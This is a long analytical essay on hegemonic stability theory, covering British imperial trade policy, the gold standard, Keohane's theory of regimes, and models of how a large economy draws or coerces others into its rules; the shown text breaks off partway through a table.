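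Eichengreen's model suggests that a hegemon's size would have been a disadvantage in forcing other countries to stay on gold. Suppose, for example, that either of two countries can devalue and take 6 units of output from the other. Each devaluation also disrupts payments, which reduces total output by 10 units, and the two countries share this loss in proportion to their size.

If the two countries are equally large, the one that devalues first gains 6 and bears 5 of the cost, so it is 1 ahead, while the other loses 11. The second country will retaliate, because devaluing too would win back 6 and lose it another 5, reducing its total loss to 10. Both would then be down 10, so neither has a reason to devalue first.

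Now suppose that the hegemon makes up 80% of the combined economy. The small country gains 6 by devaluing and bears only 2 of the cost, so it is 4 ahead. The hegemon loses 14, but retaliating would raise its loss to 16, because most of the extra disruption would fall on it. The small country can therefore expect to devalue without retaliation. The hegemon's best course is to offer it something between 4 and 14 to stay, which gives other small countries a reason to threaten to leave.

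In this model, a hegemon is more likely to pay than to punish. Eichengreen admits that this result could change if small countries suffer more from disruption because they trade more, or if the hegemon retaliates to build a reputation.

In normal years, he thinks, central banks kept in step mainly because they had the same goals. They put protecting their gold reserves first and faced little pressure to reduce unemployment, which economists did not yet understand well. Britain made it easier for them to move together by giving them one central bank to follow.

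Kindleberger thought a leader mattered most in a crisis, but that was when the Bank of England did least. In 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank was in a position to be a "borrower of last resort", and Paris was the potential lender. Treating Paris as a second hegemonic centre could save the theory, but a single country would then no longer explain why the system lasted. Eichengreen therefore credits cooperation.

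### What Britain meant to supply and what came as a by-product

Britain's open market is the best candidate for something it supplied on purpose, though mainly for its own consumers. After 1849 foreign wheat made up about 40% of British consumption, so most households had an interest in keeping the market open. It stayed open through the long fall in prices from 1873 to 1896, and foreign farmers could sell there while other countries were raising duties. Providing such a market was the first of Kindleberger's tasks, and Britain did it reliably because of domestic politics.

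London's banks charged for handling bills, and its investors bought foreign bonds because they expected to earn more abroad. Foreign central banks added to their sterling reserves more quickly from the 1890s, which may have prevented a shortage of money as trade grew. No British government had set out to provide a reserve currency. The City of London may have earned some rent from its dominant position, but merchants could also use Paris or Berlin, and many presumably chose London because it was cheaper or more convenient.

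Much of what supported an open world economy came from sources other than Britain. The supply of new gold depended on discoveries and technology much more than on British power. France supplied emergency credit and, together with Belgium and Italy, contributed more of the treaty network than Britain did. Each country that adopted the gold standard also made it more useful to the others.

Britain's ability to supply by-products depended on conditions it did not control. The historian Marcello de Cecco, whose argument Eichengreen summarises, thinks the monetary system was already weakening before 1914. The United States had no central bank until shortly before the war, so when it needed more money each planting and harvest season, it imported gold, mostly from London. As the American economy grew, these withdrawals grew relative to the Bank of England's £30 million in gold.

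## How did Britain treat those who could not refuse it?

Britain seldom used its power to open markets in Europe, but it did so elsewhere. An 1838 treaty with Britain fixed the Ottoman Empire's import and export duties. Britain then forced treaties on China by war, and in India it controlled the tariff itself. Weak partners should get worse terms than strong ones if a hegemon's conduct depends on what others can refuse, but not if it depends only on the hegemon's own character.

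### Low tariffs by treaty

The Anglo-Ottoman convention of August 1838 set a 5% duty on imports and removed many local charges on trade. The duty on exports was 12%, with 9% due where the merchant bought the goods and 3% when they left the country. The convention therefore taxed Ottoman exports more heavily than imports, and the sultan could not change either rate on his own. The other European states and the United States also signed up, so Britain did not keep the market for itself.

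Davison (2015), in *Britain, the International Spectrum, and the Eastern Question, 1827-1841*, traces the convention to Ottoman needs as well as British interests. The sultan wanted help against Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, whose army had defeated the sultan's and still held Syria. The sultan probably agreed more willingly than China did to its treaties, but he had little bargaining power.

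From 1840 to 1913, Ottoman exports grew about ninefold by volume and imports about tenfold, or roughly 3% a year, even though the empire was losing territory. By Bairoch's figures, European exports grew faster than this in every decade from the 1840s to the 1860s, so the treaty may have added little to what industrial Europe would have bought and sold anyway. Its more certain effect was that the Ottoman government could not raise its import duty when it needed money or wanted to protect an industry.

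After defeating China in the first Opium War, Britain made it sign a treaty in 1842 that gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports and required China to pay 21 million silver dollars. Later agreements held most duties to about 5% and put British residents under British courts. In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, Gallagher and Robinson (1953) judged the commercial results poor, because the wars made it easier to bring in British goods but won few new customers. The wars also put Chinese society under strains that showed in the Taiping Rebellion, and the British government then tried to prop up the regime it had weakened.

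Russian grain was very useful to Britain, but Russia refused to consider free trade, and Britain could not force it to. The British encouraged grain growing in the Ottoman Empire instead, because they could press the government there into a liberal trade policy.

### The imperialism of free trade

Gallagher and Robinson argued that British governments wanted secure conditions for trade throughout the century and chose the cheapest way to get them, a policy they summarized as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Earlier historians had described mid-Victorian Britain as indifferent to empire, since free trade seemed to make colonies unnecessary. Gallagher and Robinson replied that between 1841 and 1851 Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places.

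Informal control meant influence over a country that kept its own government. It could rest on a treaty, a naval squadron or a loan. How much pressure Britain applied depended on the value of the territory, the strength of its government, the willingness of its rulers to collaborate, and whether rival powers would interfere. Once landowners and merchants in a country such as Argentina depended on exports for their income, they often defended the conditions that exporting required, so Britain seldom needed to intervene.

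On this account, self-government for Canada and warships at Canton were part of the same policy. This matters for hegemonic stability theory because much of the evidence for British restraint comes from Europe, where Britain could expect resistance.

Critics have objected that mid-Victorian ministers did not hold so broad a view of what a government should do for its traders. The idea of informal control is also elastic. Gallagher and Robinson themselves wrote that the attraction of British trade did more than British intervention to remove an uncooperative ruler in Argentina in the 1840s. If ordinary trade can make a country part of an empire, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. Nevertheless, according to *Informal Empire*, a history of the term, Gallagher and Robinson's ideas are arguably as influential as ever, despite challenges from scholars in postcolonial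 and cultural studies.

Gallagher and Robinson saw Britain's willingness to settle for security for trade, instead of demanding a monopoly, as the distinctive feature of this kind of imperialism. The Ottoman convention fits that description, but an earlier treaty with Brazil does not. The British navy had carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil to escape Napoleon, and in 1810 Britain's representative obtained a treaty with no end date that set a lower tariff on British goods than on Portugal's own.

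### Canada's tariff and India's

In 1859 two British possessions raised their import duties. One of them, the Province of Canada, wanted revenue, and its new rates also protected local manufacturers. When Sheffield's manufacturers complained to London, the Canadian finance minister, Alexander Galt, answered that self-government would mean nothing if Canadians could not decide their own taxes. The British government let the tariff stand.

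India's government introduced its import duty to help pay for suppressing the revolt of 1857. *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* (Daunton, 2023) describes how the cotton manufacturers of Lancashire, who sold a great deal of cloth in India, got the duty reduced in 1862 and abolished in 1882. Short of money again, the Indian government brought back a duty on cotton goods in 1894. The manufacturers objected, so the government put an excise, a tax on domestic production, on cloth from Indian mills.

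A matching excise cancels a tariff's protection. Suppose British and Indian cloth both cost 100 rupees a bale. A 5% import duty raises the price of the British cloth to 105, so an Indian mill can charge up to 105 and keep the difference. If the mill must also pay a 5% excise, neither producer has an advantage, and Indian customers pay the tax whichever cloth they buy. Jamsetji Tata, who owned two of the mills, opposed the excise. In 1896 the government reduced both taxes.

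British officials in India had wanted the import duty. The alternatives were to raise the land or salt tax, which might cause unrest, or to tax the incomes of British civilians and Indian landlords, who had resisted income tax. But the viceroy answered to the Secretary of State for India, a cabinet member in London, and Lancashire was the region that swung general elections.

India's position improved after the First World War, in which about 1.2 million Indian soldiers served overseas. Britain gave India some control over its taxes to deal with the war debt. Nationalism was making India more expensive to govern, and Lancashire had become less important in British elections. By 1930 tariffs supplied 40% of India's net revenue. Indian mills made 11% of the cloth India consumed in 1900–01 and 62% in 1938–39, while the share of imports fell from 66% to 10%. The mills had been growing before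 they had much protection, so tariffs account for only part of their gains.

### The home charges and the "drain"

India's government also had to make large payments in Britain, known as the home charges. They included interest on loans, retired officials' pensions and the cost of running India's affairs from London. The charges were due in sterling, but India collected its taxes in silver rupees, and silver was losing value. If the rupee falls from 2 shillings to 1 shilling and 4 pence, a £1 million bill rises from 10 million rupees to 15 million.

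India paid for British troops stationed there and for Indian troops that Britain sent elsewhere, including 11,000 to China in 1860 and 12,000 to Ethiopia in 1867–68. So Indian taxpayers helped pay for the second war that opened China's ports.

According to Daunton, the cotton trader Dadabhai Naoroji, who in 1892 became the first Indian elected to the House of Commons, centred his case against British policy on taxes raised in India and spent in Britain. He argued that they drained India of £30 million a year. He did not ask for independence, and he credited the British with law and order and English education. He complained that Britain had promised to govern for the benefit of Indians but was making them poorer.

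Naoroji put the total that Britain had drawn from India at hundreds of millions of pounds, or more probably several billion. The method of calculation alone can produce a range that wide. A drain of £30 million a year comes to £1.5 billion over fifty years, but almost £6.3 billion with interest at 5%. Estimates also depend on which payments are included. Interest on a railway loan was payment for credit rather than extraction if India could not have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere. India gained nothing from the expedition to Ethiopia, so its share of the cost was extraction.

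Many payments bought something useful but also included a rent. India's government guaranteed British investors a 5% return on its railways, which gave them little reason to care how well the money was spent. One British official, whom Gallagher and Robinson quote, said it was all the same to the investor whether his funds were "thrown into the Hooghly or converted into bricks and mortar". The India Office in London also favoured British firms for railway contracts even when others were more competitive. India did get railways, but it probably paid more than it had to, and the excess was a rent.

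Daunton finds it hard to deny that wealth drained from India, but he does not blame British rule for everything that went wrong. The share of India's workforce in industry fell from about 15–18% in 1800 to 10% in 1900, mainly because machine-made cloth had become so cheap. Indian weavers would have faced that competition under any government, though an independent one could have taxed the imports.

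India's payments also helped Britain to afford its open market. In 1910 Britain had a surplus of £60 million in its dealings with India, which helped to cover deficits of £50 million with the United States and £45 million with the rest of Europe.

### Who paid for the empire, and who gained

Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to answer this question for the whole empire in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986). Balachandran's review of the book, *Imperialism* (1990), reports their figures. Britain spent more per person on defence than other developed countries, while most colonies spent less than comparable independent states. Each British resident would have saved £0.63 a year if Britain had had no empire and had kept defence spending at the French and German level. Subsidies and the effect of colonial borrowing on British interest rates, among other items, raise the annual cost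 of empire to £0.95 per resident.

Colonies gained at the expense of British taxpayers, and the self-governing ones gained more than India did. To find out which Britons profited, Davis and Huttenback went through the shareholder registers of 260 companies. Aristocrats and London businessmen favored shares in imperial firms more than other investors did. The upper classes got more out of the empire than they paid in taxes, and the middle classes paid the difference. Even investors did not always do well, since returns in the empire were usually higher than elsewhere until the early 1880s and then lower for about two decades.

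Avner Offer (1993), in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, disputes both the returns and the defence costs. He finds that Britain's defence spending compared well with that of France and Germany, which also had conscription. Conscription takes young men out of work, a cost that budgets do not show. Britain imported so much of its food that it would have needed a large navy even without colonies. Offer thinks the unequal sharing of costs within the empire fits the economic theory of alliances, which Olson and Zeckhauser applied to NATO. The self-governing colonies were in that sense free riding, though they sent 1.2 million men in the First World War.

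O'Brien, in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, sides more with Davis and Huttenback, arguing that imperial spending was neither sufficient nor necessary for Britain's economic growth and took the place of social reform at home. But Balachandran points out that whether Britain gained and whether the colonies lost are separate questions. A colony can be worse off under an empire that also loses money, because some of what the colony pays goes to private investors or is wasted.

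Cheap borrowing is the best evidence that poor colonies got something valuable. Ferguson and Schularick (2006), in *The Empire Effect*, collected the yields on government bonds of 57 countries and colonies that traded in London between 1880 and 1913. Borrowers in the empire paid an average of 3.89%, and independent countries paid 6.30%. After allowing for debt, trade policy, membership of the gold standard and other factors, they estimate that colonial status lowered yields by about one percentage point, and by about 1.75 points for African and Asian colonies. On a loan of £10 million, 1.75 points saves £175,000 a year in interest. Ferguson and Schularick think investors trusted British-run governments to manage money soundly and honour contracts.

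Accominotti, Flandreau and colleagues argue in *Black Man's Burden* that these estimates are biased because they treat British rule as one more influence on the interest rate, alongside debt or the gold standard. In their view, British rule changed the whole basis on which a colony borrowed. They also find that the benefits were unevenly distributed.

Lenders charged colonies lower interest rates partly because colonies could not default. When Argentina stopped paying in the early 1890s, its creditors shared the loss from a bad year, but India's taxpayers had to keep paying whatever the state of the harvest. British officials had decided to take out India's loans, and the low rates were worth less to taxpayers who had no say in what the money was borrowed for.

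### The campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the strongest example of it making a sacrifice for others. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop other countries from continuing it. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain lost an average of 1.78% of its national income a year to this effort, and about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of their income between 1975 and 1996.

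The largest items in this figure are the income Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade, at 0.55% of national income, and the fall in its exports to its own West Indian colonies, at 0.54%. These were real losses, but they came from ceasing to profit from slavery. Paying a navy to stop others is much closer to what the theory means by supplying a public good, and patrols, diplomacy and legal work together cost only about 0.05%.

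The Royal Navy's anti-slavery patrols were also not very effective by themselves. At their peak around 1850, they occupied over 14% of the navy, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Over the whole campaign, they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, while slavers carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade shrank sharply only when Brazil, the largest remaining market, enacted a law against it in 1850.

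Brazil acted under British coercion. Parliament had authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839 and did the same for Brazilian ships in 1845, and Britain fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. But when French opinion turned against an agreement that let each navy search the other's merchant ships, Britain agreed in 1845 to suspend it. Britain therefore enforced even its most generous policy mainly against states that could not stop it. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more sceptical study of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

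Kaufmann and Pape find no noticeable material benefit to Britain, so Olson's reason for a large state to pay alone does not apply. They explain Britain's action through domestic politics instead. The core of the abolitionist movement was Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish the nation for slavery, and they connected slavery with the privileges of the aristocracy and the established church at home. In 1791–92 abolitionists presented Parliament with 519 petitions carrying about 390,000 signatures.

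Dissenters were never a majority, but the main parties needed them. In 1807 the Tory elite saw abolition as a less dangerous concession than electoral reform. After the reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in British colonies, and it paid the planters £20 million in compensation. The abolition movement suffered a defeat in 1846, the year of Corn Law repeal, when Parliament also stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar. This helped the slave plantations of Cuba and Brazil.

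### Exit, votes and lobbies

Canada kept its tariff while India lost its own. Unlike India, Canada had an elected government and a border with the United States. In 1849, merchants in Montreal had publicly proposed joining the Americans, and London could not easily have held the province by force. Representation in Parliament cannot explain the difference, because neither Canada nor India elected members. Naoroji sat for a London constituency and was one member against Lancashire's dozens. British lobbies cannot explain the difference alone either, since manufacturers complained about both tariffs, although Lancashire had more votes than Sheffield and more to lose.

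Flandreau, Accominotti and colleagues (2010), in *Black man's burden, white man's welfare*, apply this reasoning to the whole empire between 1880 and 1914. They argue that white colonies got a better deal because they could credibly threaten to leave, and they find evidence of welfare losses in colonies where non-whites predominated. Another obvious explanation is that the British favoured people like themselves, and racism certainly kept Indians out of senior posts. The two explanations are hard to separate because the colonies that could threaten to leave were usually also the ones populated by people like the British.

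Two other cases suggest that the ability to refuse mattered in its own right. The Boer republics in southern Africa had white governments but no coastline. Britain kept them from the Indian Ocean by annexing Natal and blocking their access to other harbours, then used their dependence on British ports to dominate them. Japan accepted a low-tariff treaty in 1858 but later became much stronger. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its special courts there, and Japan regained full control of its tariff in 1911.

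A partner's alternatives limited what Britain could take, but British politics decided how much it took and who benefited. India could not refuse the cotton duty when the viceroy wanted it, or its removal when Lancashire wanted that. Dissenters used the same kind of power over weak states for a purpose that cost Britain money. In Lanoszka's terms, such states were dominated whether or not Britain profited, because a change of coalition in London could change their treatment without their consent.

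During the Second World War, Britain came to owe India large sums in sterling. Under an agreement made just before the war, India paid for its own defence and Britain paid for Indian forces overseas, which became very expensive with the war in Burma and the Middle East. In August 1944 Winston Churchill, then prime minister, claimed the right to reduce the debt. Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, compared this to taking a cab to catch a life-or-death train while telling the driver that you would not pay. As Daunton explains, cancelling the debt would have meant more unrest and more troops to contain it, and Britain could no longer afford to hold India by force.

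## Can an open world economy last without a hegemon?

By 1945 the United States was the only country strong enough to organise the world economy. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that the cooperation it had organised could survive American decline.

He did not think this cooperation had begun as a free agreement among equals. During and just after the war, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to refuse American plans. Still, countries might need a hegemon to set up such arrangements but not to keep them going.

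### Cooperation between states that meet again

Keohane starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating but each gains more by cheating. Suppose two countries trade every year. If both keep their markets open, each gains 10. If only one closes its market, it gains 14 and the other gains nothing. If both close, each gains 4. In a single year, each country does better by closing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4.

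When the same countries trade every year, closing a market leads to losses in later years. Let d be today's value of a gain of 1 next year. d is low for a government that is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Suppose each country stays open until the other closes, and then closes for good. A country that closes first gains 4 this year and loses 6 in every later year. Those losses are worth 6d/(1 − d) today, so staying open is at least as good as closing if d is at least 0.4.

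Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. If the partner closes its market for one year and then reopens it, the cheat loses 6 only once, and d must be at least two thirds. Even patient countries may not cooperate, because if each expects the other to stay closed, neither has a reason to open.

### What institutions add

Keohane thought institutions help governments reach and keep such bargains. He used "regime" for the principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in a field such as trade. His main example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty under which countries had negotiated tariff cuts since 1947.

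In his account, information is the most important thing a regime supplies. He compares governments to people buying used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments likewise miss agreements that would benefit both sides because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word. A regime sets a standard for judging each member's conduct, and its officials can supply information that all members trust. A regime may also expose cheating sooner. In the trade example, if a country could close its market for two years before its partner noticed, it would gain the extra 4 twice, and d would have to be at least 0.63 instead of 0.4.

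Common rules also make agreements easier to negotiate. The OECD had 24 members when Keohane wrote, which makes 276 pairs of countries, and a separate treaty for each pair would take far more negotiating than one set of rules. When the rules cover many goods, governments also have more to lose by cheating. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. It may refuse to impose the quotas because it could lose foreign markets for its semiconductors if it breaks GATT's rules.

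Keohane gives formal punishment only a small role. He reports that countries had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and to no effect. He relies more on reputation, because a government that breaks its word makes its own future agreements harder to reach. But reputation is less of a restraint on a country with a very large market, since others may keep dealing with it even if they distrust it.

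Regimes are harder to create than to keep because governments must reach the first agreement without an existing regime to help them. Once a regime exists, officials know one another and have a place to negotiate. Keohane borrows a model of cooperation between large firms from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which conditions must be much better to start cooperation than to sustain it. Governments may even keep a regime that all of them would have designed differently, because replacing it would be difficult and might fail.

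He therefore expected a long delay between American decline and any breakdown of cooperation. Such a delay is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test. If the world economy is still open twenty years after a hegemon's decline, it may not need a hegemon, or it may not have closed yet.

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, had already objected that hegemonic stability theory covers the supply of regimes but not governments' reasons for wanting them. The theory cannot explain why regimes were much more extensive in his day than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly the hegemon. His book suggests one reason is that common rules become more useful as countries deal with one another on more issues, because separate agreements are then more likely to conflict.

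### Why a larger hegemon may have fewer partners

Stone and colleagues combine the repeated game with Olson's theory of public goods. In their model, the hegemon decides which states should contribute to a public good and how much effort each must make. A given effort is an equal burden for every state, but it produces more if the state is larger. If any chosen state fails to contribute, the hegemon stops the whole scheme for several rounds and then restarts it.

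The smallest states are the first to drop out when the hegemon demands more, because their contributions add little to what they receive. The hegemon's threat to stop the scheme must also be believable. A larger hegemon produces more with the same effort, so it loses more by stopping, and small states have less reason to believe it would stop.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds in which the other states had a combined size of 2 and the hegemon's size ranged from 0.65 to 1. The table gives their average results.

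| Other states | Hegemon's size | Effort demanded | Share of the other states' combined size that contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly small | 0.65 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Many, mostly small | 1.00 | 2.86 | 32% |
| Fewer, more equal | 0.65 | 5.04 | 62% |
| Fewer, more equal | 1.00 | 7.40 | 54% |

A larger hegemon gets more effort from a smaller group of states. Stone and colleagues conclude that scholars had spent twenty years on the wrong puzzle, since cooperation should become easier after a hegemon declines. But the total supply of the public good rises by more than half as the hegemon grows, even though fewer states contribute, according to a calculation from the averages in the table and the model's formula for output. The simulations also hold the other states' combined size fixed, so they describe a hegemon that shrinks, whereas the United States lost ground because other economies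 grew faster.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that no state, including the hegemon, ever gains by contributing alone, which rules out Olson's privileged group. The second is that every contributor makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues admit that all states could take part if the hegemon set a separate quota for each, but they consider this unrealistic because most treaties use general formulas.

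The hegemon can also spend resources to exclude states that do not contribute. Exclusion ends free riding, and a larger hegemon is more likely to gain more from it than it spends. The hegemon can instead fund an institution that lets states react to cheating every round rather than every second round. Larger hegemons have more reason to build one because they lose more from free riding, but the largest would still choose exclusion unless it took very large resources.

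By this reasoning, the United States should have restricted its favours after 1945 instead of building institutions open to many countries. Stone and colleagues explain that it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, so excluding them would have damaged its security. If they are right, a hegemon without a dangerous rival has more reason to grant access to its market selectively. The explanation fits the history, but their model does not include the rivalry.

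### Six periods and two hegemons

In his 1976 article, Krasner measured openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how concentrated trade was in blocs of richer and poorer countries. He measured power by comparing the leading state with the second-ranked state in income per person, size of economy, trade and foreign investment. In 1880, for example, Britain's share of world trade was 2.22 times France's.

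| Period | Leading power | Trade | Does it fit the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opens | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closes modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opens again | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, the largest economy | Closes | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opens | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, declining | Stays open, and trade grows | No |

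A coin toss would also get three out of six right on average, and one of the three is doubtful. Tariffs began to rise around 1879, but Krasner dates the peak of British power to about 1880. Britain's lead in trade had hardly changed by 1890, and its lead in foreign investment was slightly larger in 1900 than in 1880. Its income per person did fall relative to the American level over those two decades, from 1.30 times to 1.05 times.

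The interwar period is also hard to classify. In 1928 the American share of world trade was only 1.26 times Britain's. Krasner left open whether the United States was strong enough to create an open system, but he was more confident that it had hardly tried to.

He attributed the poor fit to delay, arguing that governments change course only after a shock, such as the potato famine of the 1840s or the Second World War, and that their earlier policies meanwhile strengthen the groups that benefit from them. Free trade strengthened British exporters and the City of London, and weakened the farmers who might have opposed it. In the United States, Congress set tariffs through committees that gave almost any industry a hearing, so the country stayed protectionist even after it became strong enough to gain from openness. The history is persuasive, but a theory that allows delays of any length can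 fit almost any sequence of events.

Webb and Krasner followed the American case into the 1980s. The United States' share of world trade fell from 33.2% in 1948 to 25.8% in 1970, and was 27.9% in 1986. Its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from 50.1% in 1950 to 15.5% in 1970 and changed little afterwards. In the 1960s the volume of world trade grew 1.45 times as fast as output. Growth in both later slowed, but trade still grew 1.40 times as fast as output in the 1970s and 1.38 times as fast from 1980 to 1987.

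Governments had meanwhile turned to quotas and other barriers that tariff rates do not measure. The share of American manufactured imports under such restrictions rose from 6% in 1980 to 13% in 1983, and in the European Community it rose from 11% to 15%. Webb and Krasner found no comparable figures for the 1950s and 1960s, so they could not tell whether protection as a whole had increased.

Kindleberger's version of the theory, which is more about crises than ordinary years, did somewhat better. When several poor countries could not pay their debts in the early 1980s, the United States kept its market open and made emergency loans. Webb and Krasner also point out that the countries most involved in this open economy were American allies, which had less reason to fear one another's growth. Openness may therefore have owed as much to the Cold War as to the size of the American economy.

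In a 1992 article on the concentration of capabilities and trade, the political scientist Edward Mansfield measured how unequally the major powers shared military and economic resources, rather than asking whether a hegemon existed. His index takes the sum of the powers' squared shares, subtracts 1/N, divides by 1 − 1/N and takes the square root, where N is the number of powers. Five equal powers score 0. If one has 60% of the resources and the other four have 10% each, the score is 0.5, and if one has everything, the score is 1.

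Mansfield found a U-shaped relation between trade and the concentration of power. Trade made up a larger share of world output when power was either highly concentrated or fairly evenly spread than when it was in between. One explanation is the optimal tariff. Countries gain little from tariffs when power is evenly spread and more when there are a few large countries, while a single dominant country may avoid tariffs for strategic reasons such as those Gowa described. If this is right, a hegemon's decline may reduce trade at first and increase it later.

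Even so, if each of the three periods, the two hegemonies and the gap between them, had even odds of being open or closed, the sequence of open, closed and open would occur by chance one time in eight. Annual figures provide more observations, but they cover the same two hegemonies, and neighbouring years resemble one another. The pattern also has many other possible causes. Railways and steamships cut the cost of transport in the nineteenth century, for example, and the slump of the 1930s reduced trade and gave governments a reason to raise tariffs.

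### Had the United States declined at all?

It is also unclear whether or when American hegemony ended. Strange (1987), in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, argued that the United States still dominated the world's security, production, finance and knowledge. She suspected that talk of decline let Americans deny responsibility for their effect on other countries. She also warned, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Can you guess the source?* (2011), that the myth might do harm, because a country that believes it has lost its power may look after only itself.

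Bruce Russett questioned whether American power had declined in a 1985 article that distinguished a state's resources from its ability to get the results it wants. Webb and Krasner called his case forceful and agreed that the United States was still far larger than any competitor, and far larger than Britain had been at its peak. But they thought it had lost ground in particular areas. In 1967, for example, it had enough spare oil production to defeat an Arab embargo, but by 1973 it no longer did.

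If Strange and Russett were right, trade stayed open in the 1980s under a hegemon, as the theory predicts, and Keohane's argument had not yet been tested. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, thinks American capacity to lead was rising when Keohane wrote. He holds that it fell below its 1970s level only with the election of Donald Trump in 2016.

### Trade and its rules since 2017

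World trade stopped growing faster than output after 2011, so American policy since 2017 cannot explain the whole slowdown. In January 2017 Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries had signed. The other eleven went ahead with their own version, which took effect at the end of 2018. They acted much like a k-group, since they expected to gain even without the largest member.

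The World Trade Organization (WTO), which had absorbed GATT in 1995, fared worse. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which since December 2019 has had too few members to hear new cases. The European Union and some other members set up a substitute in 2020, but a country that hasn't joined it can still keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the original body, which can't hear the case.

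In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, but world trade kept growing. In October the WTO reported that the volume of goods trade in the first half of the year was 4.9% higher than a year earlier. Some of this growth was temporary, because importers had hurried to buy before the tariffs took effect. The WTO also estimated that about 72% of world goods trade still took place on its most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80%. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The same month, the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded negotiations on another with India.

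So far this looks more like Keohane's long delay than like the 1930s. Most other countries have kept trading under common rules, although the largest economy has broken many of them. The repeated game suggests that the rules restrain a very large economy less because it loses less from retaliation. In the earlier example, a country that closed its market lost 6 in each later year. If a much larger country would lose only 1, d would have to be at least 0.8 for it to stay open. Harry Johnson showed that a country with much more market power than its trading partners can come out ahead even after retaliation. The threat of retaliation would not deter a country in that position, however patient it was.

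## When does a large economy gain by coercing others?

A country that loses little by closing its market can threaten to close it. But a large market also attracts other countries without threats, so the country may gain nothing by threatening them. Economists have recently modelled both possibilities.

### How a large market draws others to its rules

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2026) makes two main assumptions. The first is that countries prefer different policies, such as product standards, tax systems and forms of government. The second is that countries trade more when their policies are similar, partly because a firm that meets one set of rules can then sell in both countries. This similarity is called policy alignment.

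In an earlier version of the paper, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) place countries evenly around a circle according to the policies they prefer. The country whose preferences differ most from the hegemon's is directly opposite it. A country can adopt any policy, but the further that policy is from the one it prefers, the worse off it is.

Suppose that trade with all the small countries together is worth 8 to each country if their policies match, and 4 if their policies are opposite. The hegemon is four fifths as large as the small countries combined, so trade with it is worth up to 6.4. The country whose policy is opposite to the hegemon's would lose 6 by adopting the hegemon's policy. The table shows how that country fares.

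| Other small countries | Country opposite the hegemon | Value of its trade | Cost of changing policy | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own policies | Keeps its own | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Adopt the hegemon's | Keeps its own | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Adopt the hegemon's | Adopts the hegemon's | 14.4 | 6 | 8.4 |

This country would be best off if nobody changed policy. Once the others have adopted the hegemon's policy, it follows them, because it gets 8.4 if it does and 7.2 if it doesn't. It ends up 0.8 worse off than at the start, although nobody has threatened it. In this illustration, the small countries gain 0.6 on average and the one most like the hegemon gains 2, but the two-sevenths of them least like the hegemon lose.

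Whether countries align depends on the hegemon's size, h, relative to all the small countries combined. Let k be the cost of moving a step towards the hegemon's policy, divided by the extra trade with the small countries that the step would bring if they had all adopted that policy. In the illustration, k is 1.5.

If no other country has aligned, one that moves towards the hegemon gets closer to some small countries and further from others, so it gains only from trade with the hegemon. It therefore aligns only if the hegemon's size, h, is greater than k. If everyone else has aligned, it gains from trade with all of them and aligns if h is at least k − 1. With k at 1.5, a hegemon smaller than 0.5 cannot bring about alignment, and one larger than 1.5 always does. Between those sizes, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what countries expect each other to do.

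### Why threats pay only at intermediate size

If the hegemon threatens to stop trading with any country that does not adopt its exact policy, or that trades with a country that has not, other countries must either join its bloc or stay outside it. The two groups do not trade with each other.

A threat therefore increases the hegemon's trade with countries that join but ends its trade with those that refuse. In the illustration, if no country aligns, the hegemon still has three quarters of its full trade with the average small country, so a threat that brings in fewer than three quarters of the countries would leave it worse off. If all countries or none would align without a threat, with equal probability, the hegemon can expect seven eighths of full trade without making one. It would then gain from a threat only if more than seven eighths of the countries joined.

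The table applies the model to the same numbers. Where more than one outcome is possible, it assumes that each is equally likely.

| Hegemon's size | Without a threat | With a threat | Does it threaten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Nobody aligns | Everyone joins or nobody does | No |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Everyone aligns or nobody does | Everyone joins or nobody does | No |
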